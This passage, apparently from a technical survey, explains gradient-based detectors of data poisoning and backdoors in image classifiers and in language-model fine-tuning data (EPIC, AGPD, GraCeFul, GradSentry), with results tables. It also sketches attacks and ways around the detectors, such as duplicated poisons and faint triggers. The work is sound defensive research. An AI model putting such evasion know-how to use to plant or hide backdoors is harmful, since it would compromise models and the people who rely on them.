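$$\nabla \ell(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}) \approx \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla \ell(x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

Here $P$ is the number of poisons and $\delta_i$ is the small change to the $i$th image. If this holds throughout training, learning the poisons has the same effect as learning the wrong label for the target.

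The attacker can change each image only slightly, so most poisons never get close to the required gradient. Yang and colleagues took 500 poisons and looked for the smallest subset that still made the attack succeed. When they trained a network from scratch, that subset contained only 8% of the poisons. It contained about 90% when they trained just the last layer of an existing network, because a poison then has to match a gradient with far fewer entries.

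Effective poisons become isolated because each starts from a different image. During training, their gradients move away from their own class and towards the target's along different paths. After a few passes through the data (epochs), but before the attack takes effect, each gradient is far from its own class and from the gradients of the other effective poisons. Ineffective poisons stay in larger groups within their class.

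EPIC looks for isolated samples with k-medoids, a clustering method that chooses $k$ samples, called medoids, so that the other samples are as close as possible to their nearest medoid. After a warm-up of 10 to 30 epochs when training from scratch, EPIC chooses medoids within each class, usually 10–30% of the samples. It assigns every sample to its nearest medoid and drops any medoid that represents only itself. Training continues on the remaining samples, and EPIC repeats the procedure every few epochs.

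To save time, EPIC measures distances between gradients with respect to the last layer's input instead of full parameter gradients. For a last layer with weights $W$, this gradient is $W^\top(p - y)$, where $p$ is the model's class probabilities and $y$ is the label. In practice, EPIC therefore drops images for which the model's predictions differ from those for the rest of the class.

### How well EPIC worked

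Yang and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 in most of their tests. Gradient Matching adjusts the poisons to satisfy the equation above. Sleeper Agent uses the same technique to plant a backdoor whose trigger is not visible in the poisoned images. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target image with poisons in feature space, and Feature Collision is the *Poison Frogs* attack. The table gives averages over 20 to 100 poisoned datasets.

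| Attack | Layers trained | Attack success without EPIC | With EPIC | Accuracy without EPIC | With EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching | All, from scratch | 45% | 1% | 94.95% | 90.26% |
| Sleeper Agent | All, from scratch | 78.54% | 11.55% | 94.42% | 88.28% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last only | 86% | 1% | 94.69% | 94.80% |
| Feature Collision | Last only | 40% | 0% | 94.68% | 94.81% |
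| Bullseye Polytope | All, from a pre-trained network | 80% | 0% | 92.24% | 92.38% |

EPIC barely reduced accuracy when the defender started from a trained network, but reduced it by four to six points in training from scratch. The size of the drop depends heavily on the number of medoids. With medoids for 10% of the data, the Gradient Matching attack succeeded 2.3% of the time and accuracy was 92.50%. With 30%, the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time, but accuracy fell to 87.05%. Spectral signatures, which looks for a shared direction as SEVER does but in feature space, left the attack success rate at 10%, with an accuracy of 92.99%.

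Yang and colleagues tried dropping the samples with the highest loss and, separately, those the model was least confident about. Both rules removed more clean images than EPIC and still failed to eliminate the effective poisons. An effective poison's loss was not reliably high, because at different points in training the poison could lie inside its own class, inside the target image's class or on the boundary between them. Ambiguous clean images often have a high loss, but the model needs them. EPIC can keep those images as long as there are others like them.

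It is less clear how much clean data EPIC discards. Yang and colleagues describe the amount as small. Han and colleagues say that detectors that work without verified samples, as EPIC does, tend to discard a lot of clean data to catch the poison, and they include methods that select samples by gradient. Losing that much clean data would help explain why accuracy fell in training from scratch. Their own method, SAGE, found at least 480 of 500 poisons in every CIFAR-10 test of clean-label attacks without a trigger, and discarded less than 2% of the training data. But it needs some examples that an expert has already confirmed as poisoned.

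EPIC's theorem bounds how far dropping samples can make the training loss drift, but gives no information about how many poisons or clean samples the method drops.

*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) still called EPIC the state of the art in detecting clean-label poison and used it as a baseline. The results above show that EPIC can stop attacks, but they don't show how precisely it identifies the poisoned samples.

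### Shared or isolated?

In the small examples, EPIC and SEVER each catch poisons that the other misses. When both poisons are at (3, 3), SEVER finds them immediately, but EPIC drops nothing because five medoids cover the five distinct gradients, with two samples each. In the four-entry example, where the poisons lie on separate axes, SEVER scores both at zero, but EPIC drops them because six medoids leave each poison alone in its cluster.

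In high dimensions, real poisons can easily be isolated from each other and still push the model in one direction. Suppose 40 poisoned gradients have equal length, and each has a cosine of only 0.3 to the target's gradient but is otherwise unrelated to the others. The cosine between any two is 0.09, so they look almost independent. But the unrelated parts largely cancel in the average, which has a cosine of 0.89 to the target's gradient. SEVER might still detect the shared part if the clean gradients varied little in that direction. So a set of poisons can fit both assumptions to some extent, and which detector works better depends on how strong the shared part is relative to the clean data.

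An attacker who knows about EPIC would want the effective poisons to cluster. Yang and colleagues argued that giving poisons similar gradients throughout training would take a great deal of computation and might weaken the attack. They also say that starting from similar images doesn't produce clusters, though they leave open whether a better choice of starting images could. An attacker who can insert new data might evade EPIC more easily by including each poison twice, because EPIC keeps any medoid that represents at least one other sample. Removing exact duplicates first would stop the simplest version of this.

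### Clipping gradients instead of flagging samples

A defender can also limit how much any sample affects the model without deciding which samples are poisoned. Clipping does this by shortening every gradient longer than a chosen limit to that limit. Clipping the ten gradients in the first example to length 1 reduces their average from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.14, 0.14), although both poisoned samples are still in the data.

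Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested gradient clipping, with and without added random noise, after finding that poisoned gradients are longer on average than clean ones and point in different directions. When they retrained a network on clothing images with a white square as the trigger, the gap in length was large at first but had disappeared by the end.

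Clipping worked well against a single clean-label poison. It cut the attack's success rate from 46.58% to 9.33% for a logistic regression on a dataset of shopping records, and from 50% to 21% on CIFAR-10, where the model also lost almost half its accuracy. Attacks with several poisons still succeeded more than 94% of the time on the shopping records at every clipping level, although the average number of poisons they needed rose from about 1 to about 5. Adding enough noise to stop these attacks made the model nearly useless.

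Clipping also failed against an attack designed to lower overall accuracy. The poison consisted of 4,320 images, of which 3,970 were copies of the same coat. Shortening each copy's gradient does little when there are thousands of them. A method like EPIC would not identify the copies as isolated either.

### When the model has too many parameters

Clipping has a further weakness, which grows with the size of the model. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, considers $H$ honest samples, $P$ poisoned samples and a model with $D$ parameters. He proves that, under certain conditions, an attacker can make training settle on any model at all once

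$$D \ge 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

This holds even if the defender replaces the average gradient with a clipped average or the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients.

This is because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With a million parameters, the cosine between two random gradients is typically about 0.001. Each honest gradient is therefore almost perpendicular to the others and to the direction the model should move, so once the defender limits their lengths, the honest gradients add up to very little. Hoang shows that if each has length 1, their expected value has length at most $12/\sqrt{D}$. So $H$ of them contribute about $12H/\sqrt{D}$, or $13H/\sqrt{D}$ with an allowance for chance. The attacker can coordinate the poisoned samples, so $P$ of them can cancel a sum of length up to $P$. Setting $P \ge 13H/\sqrt{D}$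 and rearranging gives the formula.

To attack the geometric median in linear regression, the attacker draws inputs from the same distribution as the honest ones and labels them with the desired model's predictions. That model fits every poisoned sample perfectly, so their gradients there are zero. These zero gradients keep the geometric median at zero, and training stays at that model.

The proof covers only linear and logistic regression, and it assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. It shows that training would stay at the attacker's model if it got there, but not that it always gets there. It also requires the number of parameters $D$ to be at least 1,024 and the number of honest samples to be at least $6272\,D\ln D$. Hoang concludes that, with one poisoned sample for every hundred honest ones, a linear model is secure only below about 1.7 million parameters.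 But at that size the proof requires about 150 billion honest samples. He gives a variant for smaller datasets, but with 50,000 honest samples and 11 million parameters it would require about 13 poisoned samples for every honest one.

These constants may be far too conservative. In Hoang's experiments with synthetic data, two poisoned samples among 5,002 severely damaged a linear regression, even though the defender discarded the most extreme values of each gradient entry before averaging. On two sets of small greyscale images, when up to 1% of the data was poisoned, making a linear classifier larger improved its performance at first but eventually worsened it. In these experiments the attacker chose the poisoned gradients directly, which is easier than finding images that produce them.

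Hoang argues only informally that a similar threshold might apply to neural networks. Their gradients don't point equally in all directions, and he expects the danger to begin at larger values of $D$ than in the linear case.

The theorem doesn't cover detectors. Hoang suggests that his reasoning might extend to any sensible way of combining gradients, but SEVER gives some reason to doubt this. For linear regression with well-behaved inputs, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that filtering can bring the model's parameters within a distance of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the correct ones, whatever the dimension. The proof needs an unrealistic number of samples, of order $D^5/\varepsilon^2$, but it shows that high dimension alone doesn't make poisoning impossible to defend against. Clipping uses only the length of each gradient, so a detector that compares gradients with each other has more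 information. We don't yet know whether that is enough in a large neural network. A detector that relied on gradient length would do particularly badly against Hoang's simplest attack, because at the attacker's model the poisoned samples have the shortest gradients in the dataset.

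## Finding backdoored images from input and activation gradients

A detector can also take gradients with respect to the image or an internal activation, instead of the parameters, to look for the model's response to the trigger in a poisoned image.

The input gradient has one entry for each pixel value. If a model classifies a picture of a ship as a frog because of a sticker in the corner, changing the sticker should affect the prediction more than changing the rest of the picture, so the gradient should be largest at the sticker. An activation gradient shows which internal features the prediction is sensitive to. A picture of a real frog and the stickered ship can have nearly the same activations near the end of the network, since the model gives both the same label, but the model may use different features to reach that label.

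### Clustering activations

Both gradient methods below try to improve on activation clustering, a detector that uses no gradients. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) trained a network on the suspect data. They recorded its last hidden layer's activations for every training sample and compressed them to ten dimensions. They then split each class in two with k-means, which places two centres so that the samples lie as close as possible to their nearest centre.

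K-means returns two clusters whether or not a class contains poison. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes usually split roughly evenly, and 70/30 at worst, while poisoned classes split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. A defender can therefore treat an unusually small cluster as poison, as long as the attacker has corrupted less than half of the class. Retraining without the suspicious cluster and checking whether the new model assigns those images their given labels was slower but worked better. With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the clustering correctly identified 99.97% of images as clean or poisoned.

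Activation clustering does much worse when poisoned and clean images overlap in feature space. In tests reported in *RPP* (2026), it caught 97.8% of *BadNets* poisons but only 23.1% of those from WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, it caught 9.3% of the poisons and wrongly flagged 26.7% of the clean images.

A high poison rate can also defeat activation clustering, which is unusual because tests for backdoored models generally do better when there is more poison (*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, 2025). If an attacker relabels 10% of CIFAR-10 as one class, 5,000 poisoned images join the 5,000 clean ones in that class. Even a perfect split then produces two equal clusters, as a clean class does. In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against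 Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ten attacks with a single target class, at poison rates of 5% or 10%, and activation clustering caught no poisoned images in any of them. When they spread the poison over five target classes, it caught 86.88% on average.

### The trigger in the input gradients

Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, start from the idea that a backdoored network contains units that respond only to the trigger. For a network whose hidden units output zero unless their input $a_j$ is positive, the input gradient is

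$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[a_j > 0]\,\delta_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from pixel value $i$ to unit $j$, the indicator is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise, and $\delta_j$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output. A unit that only the trigger activates contributes nothing to a clean image's gradient.

The trigger's contribution on a poisoned image can be very large, because it has to outweigh all the evidence for the correct class. Chan and Ong illustrate this with a small network in which one hidden unit reads only the trigger pixel. Suppose there are 3,000 ordinary pixel values, which together are just informative enough for 99.8% accuracy, and the trigger exceeds that unit's threshold by 1. The gradient at the trigger pixel must then be more than 160 times as large as at any other pixel for the attack to work on most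 poisoned images. But they chose this network's weights by hand, and in a trained network the gradients of individual images were too noisy to show the trigger.

To reduce the noise, they combine the gradients of all the images in a class. They model each gradient as $z = \theta\mu + g$, where $\mu$ is the trigger's contribution, $\theta$ is 1 for poisoned images and 0 for clean ones, and $g$ is random noise with variance $\eta$ in every direction. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, then

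$$\mathbb{E}[zz^\top] = \varepsilon\,\mu\mu^\top + \eta I$$

The average squared projection is $\varepsilon\|\mu\|^2 + \eta$ along $\mu$ and $\eta$ along any direction perpendicular to it. The first principal component is the direction with the largest average squared projection, so it recovers the trigger's direction. SEVER makes a similar calculation with parameter gradients, and natural variation among clean samples can cause either method to find the wrong direction. In Chan and Ong's experiments, however, the recovered direction looked like the trigger when displayed as an image.

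The full procedure has six steps:

1. Compute the input gradient of every image in a class and scale each one to length 1.
2. Find the first principal component and project each gradient onto it, which leaves one number per image.
3. Fit a two-component Gaussian mixture, which treats these numbers as coming from two bell curves and assigns each image to the likelier one.
4. Measure the Wasserstein distance between the two clusters, roughly how far the points in one would have to move to match the other. The class with the largest distance is the target class, provided that its distance exceeds the average of the other classes by a chosen factor.
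5. Find the base class, the one from which the attacker took the images. To do this, recompute the smaller cluster's gradients with each other label in turn and pick the label that gives the largest average projection.
6. Recompute the gradients of the whole target class with the base class as the label, repeat steps 2 and 3, and flag the smaller cluster.

Step 6 helps because the trigger is the main reason the model classifies a poisoned ship image as a frog. With "ship" as the label, the image's gradient should therefore concentrate on the trigger.

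### Detection with input gradients

Chan and Ong tested nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with two kinds of trigger: a whole image overlaid at 20% opacity, and a single coloured pixel. In each test they altered 500 images, which is 10% of the base class, 1% of the dataset and about 9% of the images labelled as the target class. The table averages their results over the nine pairs and gives false-positive rates as shares of the clean images in the target class.

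| Trigger | Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | Input gradients, base-class label | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| Overlay | Input gradients, target-class label | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Overlay | Activation clustering | 60.6% | 28.4% |
| One pixel | Input gradients, base-class label | 94.8% | 0.8% |
| One pixel | Input gradients, target-class label | 85.6% | 3.2% |
| One pixel | Activation clustering | 75.4% | 25.3% |

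The lowest detection rate for a single pair was 84.4%. Activation clustering caught as little as 6.4%, and Chan and Ong suggest that the activations of similar-looking classes, such as cats and dogs, are hard to separate.

The Wasserstein rule found the right target class in all 18 experiments. The margin was usually wide, but when the attacker used an overlay to get trucks classified as birds, the distance was 0.0156 for birds and 0.0096 for trucks, the base class. The base class was also the runner-up in several other experiments.

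Chan and Ong do not give detection rates for any other poison rate. When they poisoned 5% of the base class, they reported only how well the model worked after repair. To repair it, they relabelled the flagged images, added the recovered trigger to images of other classes and trained for one more epoch. The repaired models classified 80–98% of triggered images correctly, about the same as with 10% poisoned.

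The procedure assumes one target class and one base class. In many of the attacks below, the attacker adds the trigger to images from every class except the target, so there is no single base class to find in step 5. A trigger that changes from image to image might also be a problem, because step 2 looks for a single shared direction.

### AGPD: comparing directions inside the network

Yuan and colleagues' method, AGPD (activation gradient based poisoned detection), benefits from having a few trusted images. *GradSentry* (2026) describes AGPD as a forerunner, in image classification, of gradient filters for language models.

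A convolutional layer produces a set of channels, each a small map of one feature across the image. AGPD takes the derivative of the labelled class's logit $z_y$ with respect to the layer's activations $h$ and averages it over the $H \times W$ positions in each channel:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{a=1}^{H}\sum_{b=1}^{W} \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial h_{:,a,b}}$$

The result has one entry per channel. AGPD differentiates the logit instead of the loss, so the gradient has no factor $p - y$ and doesn't shrink once the model has memorised the poison. AGPD also compares only the directions of the gradients. Comparing directions can't work at the last layer, because the derivative of the logit there is the same row of weights for every image with that label. Yuan and colleagues found the clearest differences in the later intermediate layers.

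In the first stage, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and measures, for each class, the angle $\theta_0(x_i)$ between the gradient of every image $x_i$ and that of a trusted clean image $x_0$ with the same label. In the second stage, AGPD uses these angles to identify the target class. It finds the image whose gradient is farthest from the reference, measures every image's angle $\theta_*(x_i)$ to that one as well, and computes

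$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\cos\theta_0(x_i) - \cos\theta_*(x_i)\big)^2}$$

Yuan and colleagues call this the CVBT (cosine similarity variation towards basis transition). It is 0 if all the gradients point the same way and can reach 2 if they point in opposite directions. It should be larger for the target class, whose clean and poisoned images form two groups.

To decide which values are unusually large, AGPD turns each class's $\rho_k$ into a robust Z-score:

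$$z_k = \frac{\rho_k - \text{median}(\rho)}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(\rho)}$$

MAD is the median distance of the classes' values from their median. AGPD uses the layer with the highest Z-score and treats any class that scores at least $e^2 \approx 7.4$ in that layer as a target class.

The third stage searches only those classes. It gives each image a closeness to the trusted reference:

$$s(x_i) = \frac{1 - \cos\theta_*(x_i)}{\big(1 - \cos\theta_*(x_i)\big) + \big(1 - \cos\theta_0(x_i)\big)}$$

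Suppose a class has two clean images at 5° and 10° from the reference and two poisoned images at 80° and 90°, all in one plane.

| Angle from reference | Cosine with reference | Cosine with farthest | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.996 | 0.087 | 0.996 |
| 10° | 0.985 | 0.174 | 0.982 |
| 80°, poisoned | 0.174 | 0.985 | 0.018 |
| 90°, poisoned | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The CVBT is 0.89, compared with 0.01 for a class whose images lie at 2°, 5°, 8° and 10°. AGPD removes images with a closeness below 0.05, here both poisoned images, then finds the farthest remaining image and repeats.

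The farthest image always has a closeness of 0, so every round removes at least one image, even when only clean ones remain. AGPD therefore runs until the class is empty, then works out when it should have stopped. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the distribution of closeness values changed between rounds. The changes tend to be large while AGPD is removing poisoned images, small once most of them are gone, and large again as it starts removing clean images. AGPD finds the stretch of ten rounds whose changes have the lowest mean plus five standard deviations, and keeps only the removals made before the midpoint of that stretch.

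AGPD needs at least one trusted image per class. Yuan and colleagues used ten, or 100 images for CIFAR-10, but with only one per class it still caught over 90% of the poisoned images in many attacks. The choice of trusted images made little difference except against BadNets, where the detection rate had a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points over 30 random selections.

### How well AGPD worked

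Yuan and colleagues ran 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They poisoned 10% of the data when the attack changed labels and 5% when it did not. These are their averages for a variant of ResNet-18:

| Detector | What it examines | CIFAR-10 detection | CIFAR-10 false positives | Tiny ImageNet detection | Tiny ImageNet false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
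| AGPD | Activation gradients | 96.66% | 0.17% | 99.92% | 0.14% |
| SCAn | Activations | 72.82% | 0.56% | 79.05% | 0.01% |
| Beatrix | Activations | 23.86% | 8.58% | 27.18% | 9.91% |
| Spectral signatures | Activations | 10.74% | 2.64% | 13.21% | 0.27% |
| Activation clustering | Activations | 6.57% | 1.93% | 3.60% | 0.91% |
| CD | Predictions on masked images | 76.76% | 32.18% | 84.21% | 34.63% |
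| STRIP | Predictions on altered images | 51.17% | 10.67% | 69.83% | 12.34% |
| ABL | Loss early in training | 43.45% | 7.06% | 72.06% | 3.24% |
| ASSET | Loss | 20.25% | 34.58% | 45.70% | 41.84% |

The Tiny ImageNet result shows how useful the trusted images are. The target class had about 450 clean images and 9,000 poisoned ones. A method that assumes most images are clean would fail here, but AGPD only has to identify which group the trusted images belong to.

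AGPD's false-positive rates look lower than Chan and Ong's partly because they are percentages of all the clean images in the dataset, including those in classes AGPD never searched. If all the false positives were in the target class, the 0.17% rate on CIFAR-10 (about 77 images) would be 1.5% of that class's clean images, and the 0.14% rate on Tiny ImageNet (about 113 images) would be a quarter.

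Some baselines may have been at a disadvantage. ASSET caught only 3.16% of *BadNets* poisons in the main comparison, but 90.70% when Yuan and colleagues switched to an ordinary ResNet-18, the network recommended for it. Confusion training, which *Towards A Proactive ML Approach* introduced, is not in the table. In a separate comparison on four attacks, it and AGPD both caught 96.9% of the poison on average, but AGPD needed far fewer clean samples than the 2,000 confusion training used and had a lower average false-positive rate (0.1% against 0.4%).

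Even at a 0.5% poison rate, AGPD caught around 90% of the poisoned images in most attacks, while activation clustering and SCAn caught almost none. Retraining on the filtered CIFAR-10 data reduced the attack success rate to 4.4% or less in eight of nine attacks and to 9.67% in the ninth, Input-Aware, which generates a different trigger for each image.

Input-Aware was also among the hardest attacks to detect. AGPD caught 88.25% of its poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and only 79.60% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. This fits a separate measurement, in which activation gradients separated clean from poisoned images better than activations did for all eight attacks tested, but only slightly for Input-Aware (0.466 against 0.457 on a scale from −1 to 1). With VGG19, an older network design, AGPD's average false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 1.87%, and it reached 8.17% against Adap-Blend,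 an attack built to keep clean and poisoned images from separating in feature space.

### Attackers who know the method

An attacker can make the two groups of gradients harder to tell apart by blending a faint trigger into images that already belong to the target class. When Yuan and colleagues tried this with the trigger at 30% opacity, the attack succeeded 88.33% of the time, but the target class had a Z-score of only 3.42 and AGPD flagged nothing.

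They then averaged over the 200 farthest images instead of using only one. This raised the detection rate to 99.96%, with 0.86% false positives. At 20% opacity, where the attack succeeded about half the time, the same change raised detection from zero to 99.52% but produced 10.97% false positives. The false positives outnumber the clean images in the target class, so AGPD must also have removed images from at least one unpoisoned class.

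Adding 1,000 mislabelled images to the target class as a distraction didn't stop AGPD from catching all the poisoned images. Its false-positive rate rose to 1.8%, mostly because it also removed the mislabelled images, which a defender would probably welcome.

### Several target classes, or none

AGPD can handle more than one target class, but a target's Z-score stands out only if most classes are clean. In an all-to-all attack, where the trigger shifts each class to the next one, every class is a target, so none is an outlier. Yuan and colleagues therefore add a fallback rule that counts any class with a CVBT above 0.3 as a target if no class has a high enough Z-score. AGPD then caught 97–98% of the poisoned images in two all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10. But they chose 0.3 by looking at CIFAR-10 results, so it may not suit other data.

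Neither method has a reported false-positive rate for a completely clean dataset. In principle both should flag nothing, because no class would pass the threshold. But Chan and Ong's method depends entirely on the factor chosen in step 4, because the Gaussian mixture always returns two clusters and one class always has the largest distance between them. All 18 of their experiments included a poisoned class, so they don't show how often a clean dataset would exceed that factor by chance. AGPD picks the highest Z-score across all layers and classes, which gives a clean class many chances to look unusual. Yuan and colleagues show that the gradients of four classes point in similar directions in a clean model, which is encouraging, but the false positives at 20% opacity show that AGPD can select a clean class by mistake.

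## Gradient filters for language-model fine-tuning data

Developers often adapt an existing language model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of prompts and answers, which they may download from a stranger. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced GraCeFul, a filter that searches such a set for backdoor samples. *GradSentry* presents a later filter for the same job. Neither filter needs trusted samples, unlike the AGPD method of Yuan and colleagues for images.

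Both filters measure gradients before fine-tuning starts. The model has not yet memorised the poison, so the gradient signal hasn't faded, and the attacker has had no influence on the model used to compute the gradients. But the trigger has no special effect on the model yet, so a poisoned sample probably stands out at this stage because of the answer the attacker wrote.

### Gradients too large to keep

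Most of the tests use Llama-2-7B, which has nearly seven billion parameters. At two bytes per entry, the gradient of a single sample is about 13 GB. Ordinary training discards gradients of this size after each step, but a detector that compares samples has to keep some information from each sample's gradient. Storing the full gradients for 5,000 samples would take about 67 terabytes.

GraCeFul and GradSentry therefore use only the output layer, the matrix $W$ that turns the last activations into a score for every token (word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. An image classifier's last-layer gradient is $(p - y)h^\top$. A language model makes one prediction per token, so its output-layer gradient is a sum of such terms:

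$$\nabla_W \ell = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - y_t)\,h_t^\top$$

Here $p_t$, $y_t$ and $h_t$ are the probabilities, label and activations for token $t$.

The output layer's gradient takes little compute because backpropagation starts at that layer and can stop there. It also directly reflects changes to the output, where a backdoor has its effect. When Wu and colleagues used the gradient of part of the first attention layer instead, the filter missed so much poison that the attacks still succeeded 60–99% of the time. The corresponding part of the last attention layer worked as well as the output layer.

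The output layer of Llama-2-7B has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so each sample's gradient there has 131 million entries. Both filters keep only a sixty-fourth of it.

### GraCeFul: clustering compressed gradients

GraCeFul works as follows:

1. Compute the output-layer gradient of each sample.
2. Apply a two-dimensional discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies.
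3. Keep the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction.
4. Reduce the result to 32 numbers, its projections onto the first 32 principal components.
5. Group the samples by hierarchical clustering, which keeps merging the most similar groups until two are left. Similarity here means the cosine between two samples' 32 numbers.
6. Discard the smaller group.

The cosine transform separates slow variation in a list of numbers from fast variation. It puts a constant list such as (5, 5, 5, 5) entirely into the lowest frequency, and most of an alternating list such as (5, −5, 5, −5) into the highest. Image compression uses it because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

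It is less clear why the transform should help here. Wu and colleagues chose it because earlier work had found that models learn a backdoor faster than the ordinary task, and that the difference shows up in low frequencies. But GraCeFul takes its gradients before the model has learned either. The columns of the matrix also have no natural order. Shuffling the hidden units consistently would leave the model's behaviour unchanged but would change which patterns count as low-frequency. The transform may be mainly a convenient way to compress the gradient. Wu and colleagues tried other layers and clustering algorithms, but did not report a test without the transform.

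In tests on four question-answering datasets with 10% of the samples poisoned, GraCeFul caught 87–89% of the poisoned samples in WebQA and at least 98.4% in FreebaseQA, NQ and CoQA. Its recall and F1 figures imply that it flagged no clean samples. The attack success rate was 0% in all 12 tests, and in 12 more on another model, Vicuna-7B.

The main competitor was CUBE, which trains the model on the suspect data for one epoch and then clusters its hidden activations. CUBE caught every poisoned sample in the Llama tests but, judging by its F1 scores, it also discarded between 10% and 66% of the clean ones. On CoQA, CUBE took 114 minutes to filter the data and GraCeFul took 40, while ordinary fine-tuning took 252.

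GraCeFul needs a lot of memory, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A sixty-fourth of the gradient is still about two million numbers per sample, so 5,000 samples take roughly 41 GB at four bytes per number.

### GradSentry: one number per sample

GradSentry gives each gradient a single score, computed from its singular values, without comparing it to other gradients. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and the singular values are the sizes of those patterns. The gradient changes the output layer mainly in one direction if one singular value is much larger than the rest, and in many directions if they are all similar.

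The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the output-layer gradient and keep the first eighth of its rows and columns.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values, $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$.
3. Divide each by their total, $p_j = \sigma_j / \sum_l \sigma_l$, so that they add up to 1.
4. Compute the normalised spectral entropy, with $k = 16$:

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j$$

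5. Flag every sample whose score exceeds a threshold.

The score is 0 if only one singular value is nonzero and 1 if all are equal. Suppose there are four singular values ($k = 4$). If they are (10, 1, 1, 1), the shares are 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08, and the score is 0.57. If they are (4, 3, 3, 3), the shares are 0.31, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.23, and the score is 0.99. Doubling every singular value changes neither score, so a gradient's length alone does not make it more suspicious.

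To set the threshold, GradSentry fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores. It assumes that the curve has one peak for clean samples and another, at higher scores, for poisoned ones. The threshold is the lowest point between them. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, GradSentry sets the threshold to 0.7.

A fixed threshold is a crude substitute because the best value varies. On FreebaseQA, the threshold that would have best separated the samples was about 0.70 with Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but often around 0.80 with Vicuna and Pythia. On WebQA with Llama-2-7B, it was about 0.82.

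### Results on four question-answering sets

*GradSentry* reports tests on the same four datasets with Llama-2-7B and 10% poison. Three of its four attacks are the ones Wu and colleagues used. BadNets, adapted to text, adds rare strings such as "cf" and "mn" to the question. AddSent adds a sentence about watching a film, and CBA places trigger words in two different parts of the prompt. The fourth attack, StyleBkd, rewrites the text in the style of the Bible.

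Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 49.75% and 99.50% of the time. After GradSentry filtered the data, the rate was 0.00% in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. These rates count only exact matches with the attacker's text, so they are lower bounds.

GradSentry also caught every poisoned sample, but on WebQA it removed many clean ones as well. The paper gives recall $R$ and F1 score $F$, from which precision follows as $FR/(2R - F)$. With 340 poisoned samples among 3,401, these are the results for BadNets on WebQA:

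| Filter | Recall | F1 | Precision | False-positive rate | Clean samples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | 100% | 71.5% | 56% | 9% | 271 |
| GraCeFul | 88.5% | 93.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| CUBE | 100% | 52.3% | 35% | 20% | 620 |

GraCeFul missed 39 poisoned samples here, yet the attack success rate after its filtering was also 0.00%. The paper presents GradSentry's perfect recall as important because even a few remaining samples might preserve the backdoor, but the 39 samples did not preserve it in this test. The two methods differed less on the other three datasets, where GradSentry's F1 was at least 97.37% and it wrongly flagged no more than about 0.6% of the clean samples.

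The accuracy figures don't show which filter is better. On FreebaseQA with AddSent, GraCeFul removed exactly the poisoned samples, and GradSentry removed those plus one clean sample. The resulting models answered 54.55% and 62.40% of clean questions correctly, respectively. A one-sample difference in training data is very unlikely to cause a gap of nearly eight points. Most of the other accuracy differences between the two filters are smaller, so they may well be noise.

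The filters differ more clearly on data without poison. GraCeFul always splits the data into two groups and discards the smaller one, so it removes samples even when none are poisoned. It discarded 48% of clean WebQA and an average of 21% across the four datasets. GradSentry discarded 11% of WebQA and less than 1% of each of the other three.

Like activation clustering, GraCeFul fails when poisoned samples outnumber clean ones. GradSentry detected all the poisoned samples at every poison rate from 1% to 90%. Its average F1 was 98.82% at rates above 50% but 82.38% at rates of 5% and below, because precision falls as the poison rate falls. At a 1% poison rate, if its false-positive rate on WebQA stayed at 9%, about one in ten flagged samples would be poisoned.

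GradSentry was also fast, at 20–50 milliseconds per sample, and it stores only one number for each. It can run on datasets too small for the clustering methods.

The paper's main tests used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model. A second set used full fine-tuning, which updates all the model's weights, and the attacks again failed every time. The recall and F1 scores are identical to the last digit in both sets, as one would expect if the filter runs before either kind of training begins, so the second set of scores is not independent evidence that the detector works.

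### Other layers

GradSentry's performance depends heavily on the choice of layer. On the BadNets version of FreebaseQA, the output layer gave an F1 of 99.80%, and several matrices in the last transformer block came close. A transformer block is one of the network's repeated units, and Llama-2-7B has 32 of them. With most matrices from the middle of the network, F1 fell to between 18% and 20%. Flagging every sample in a dataset with 10% poison gives an F1 of 18.18%, so the filter was rejecting nearly everything.

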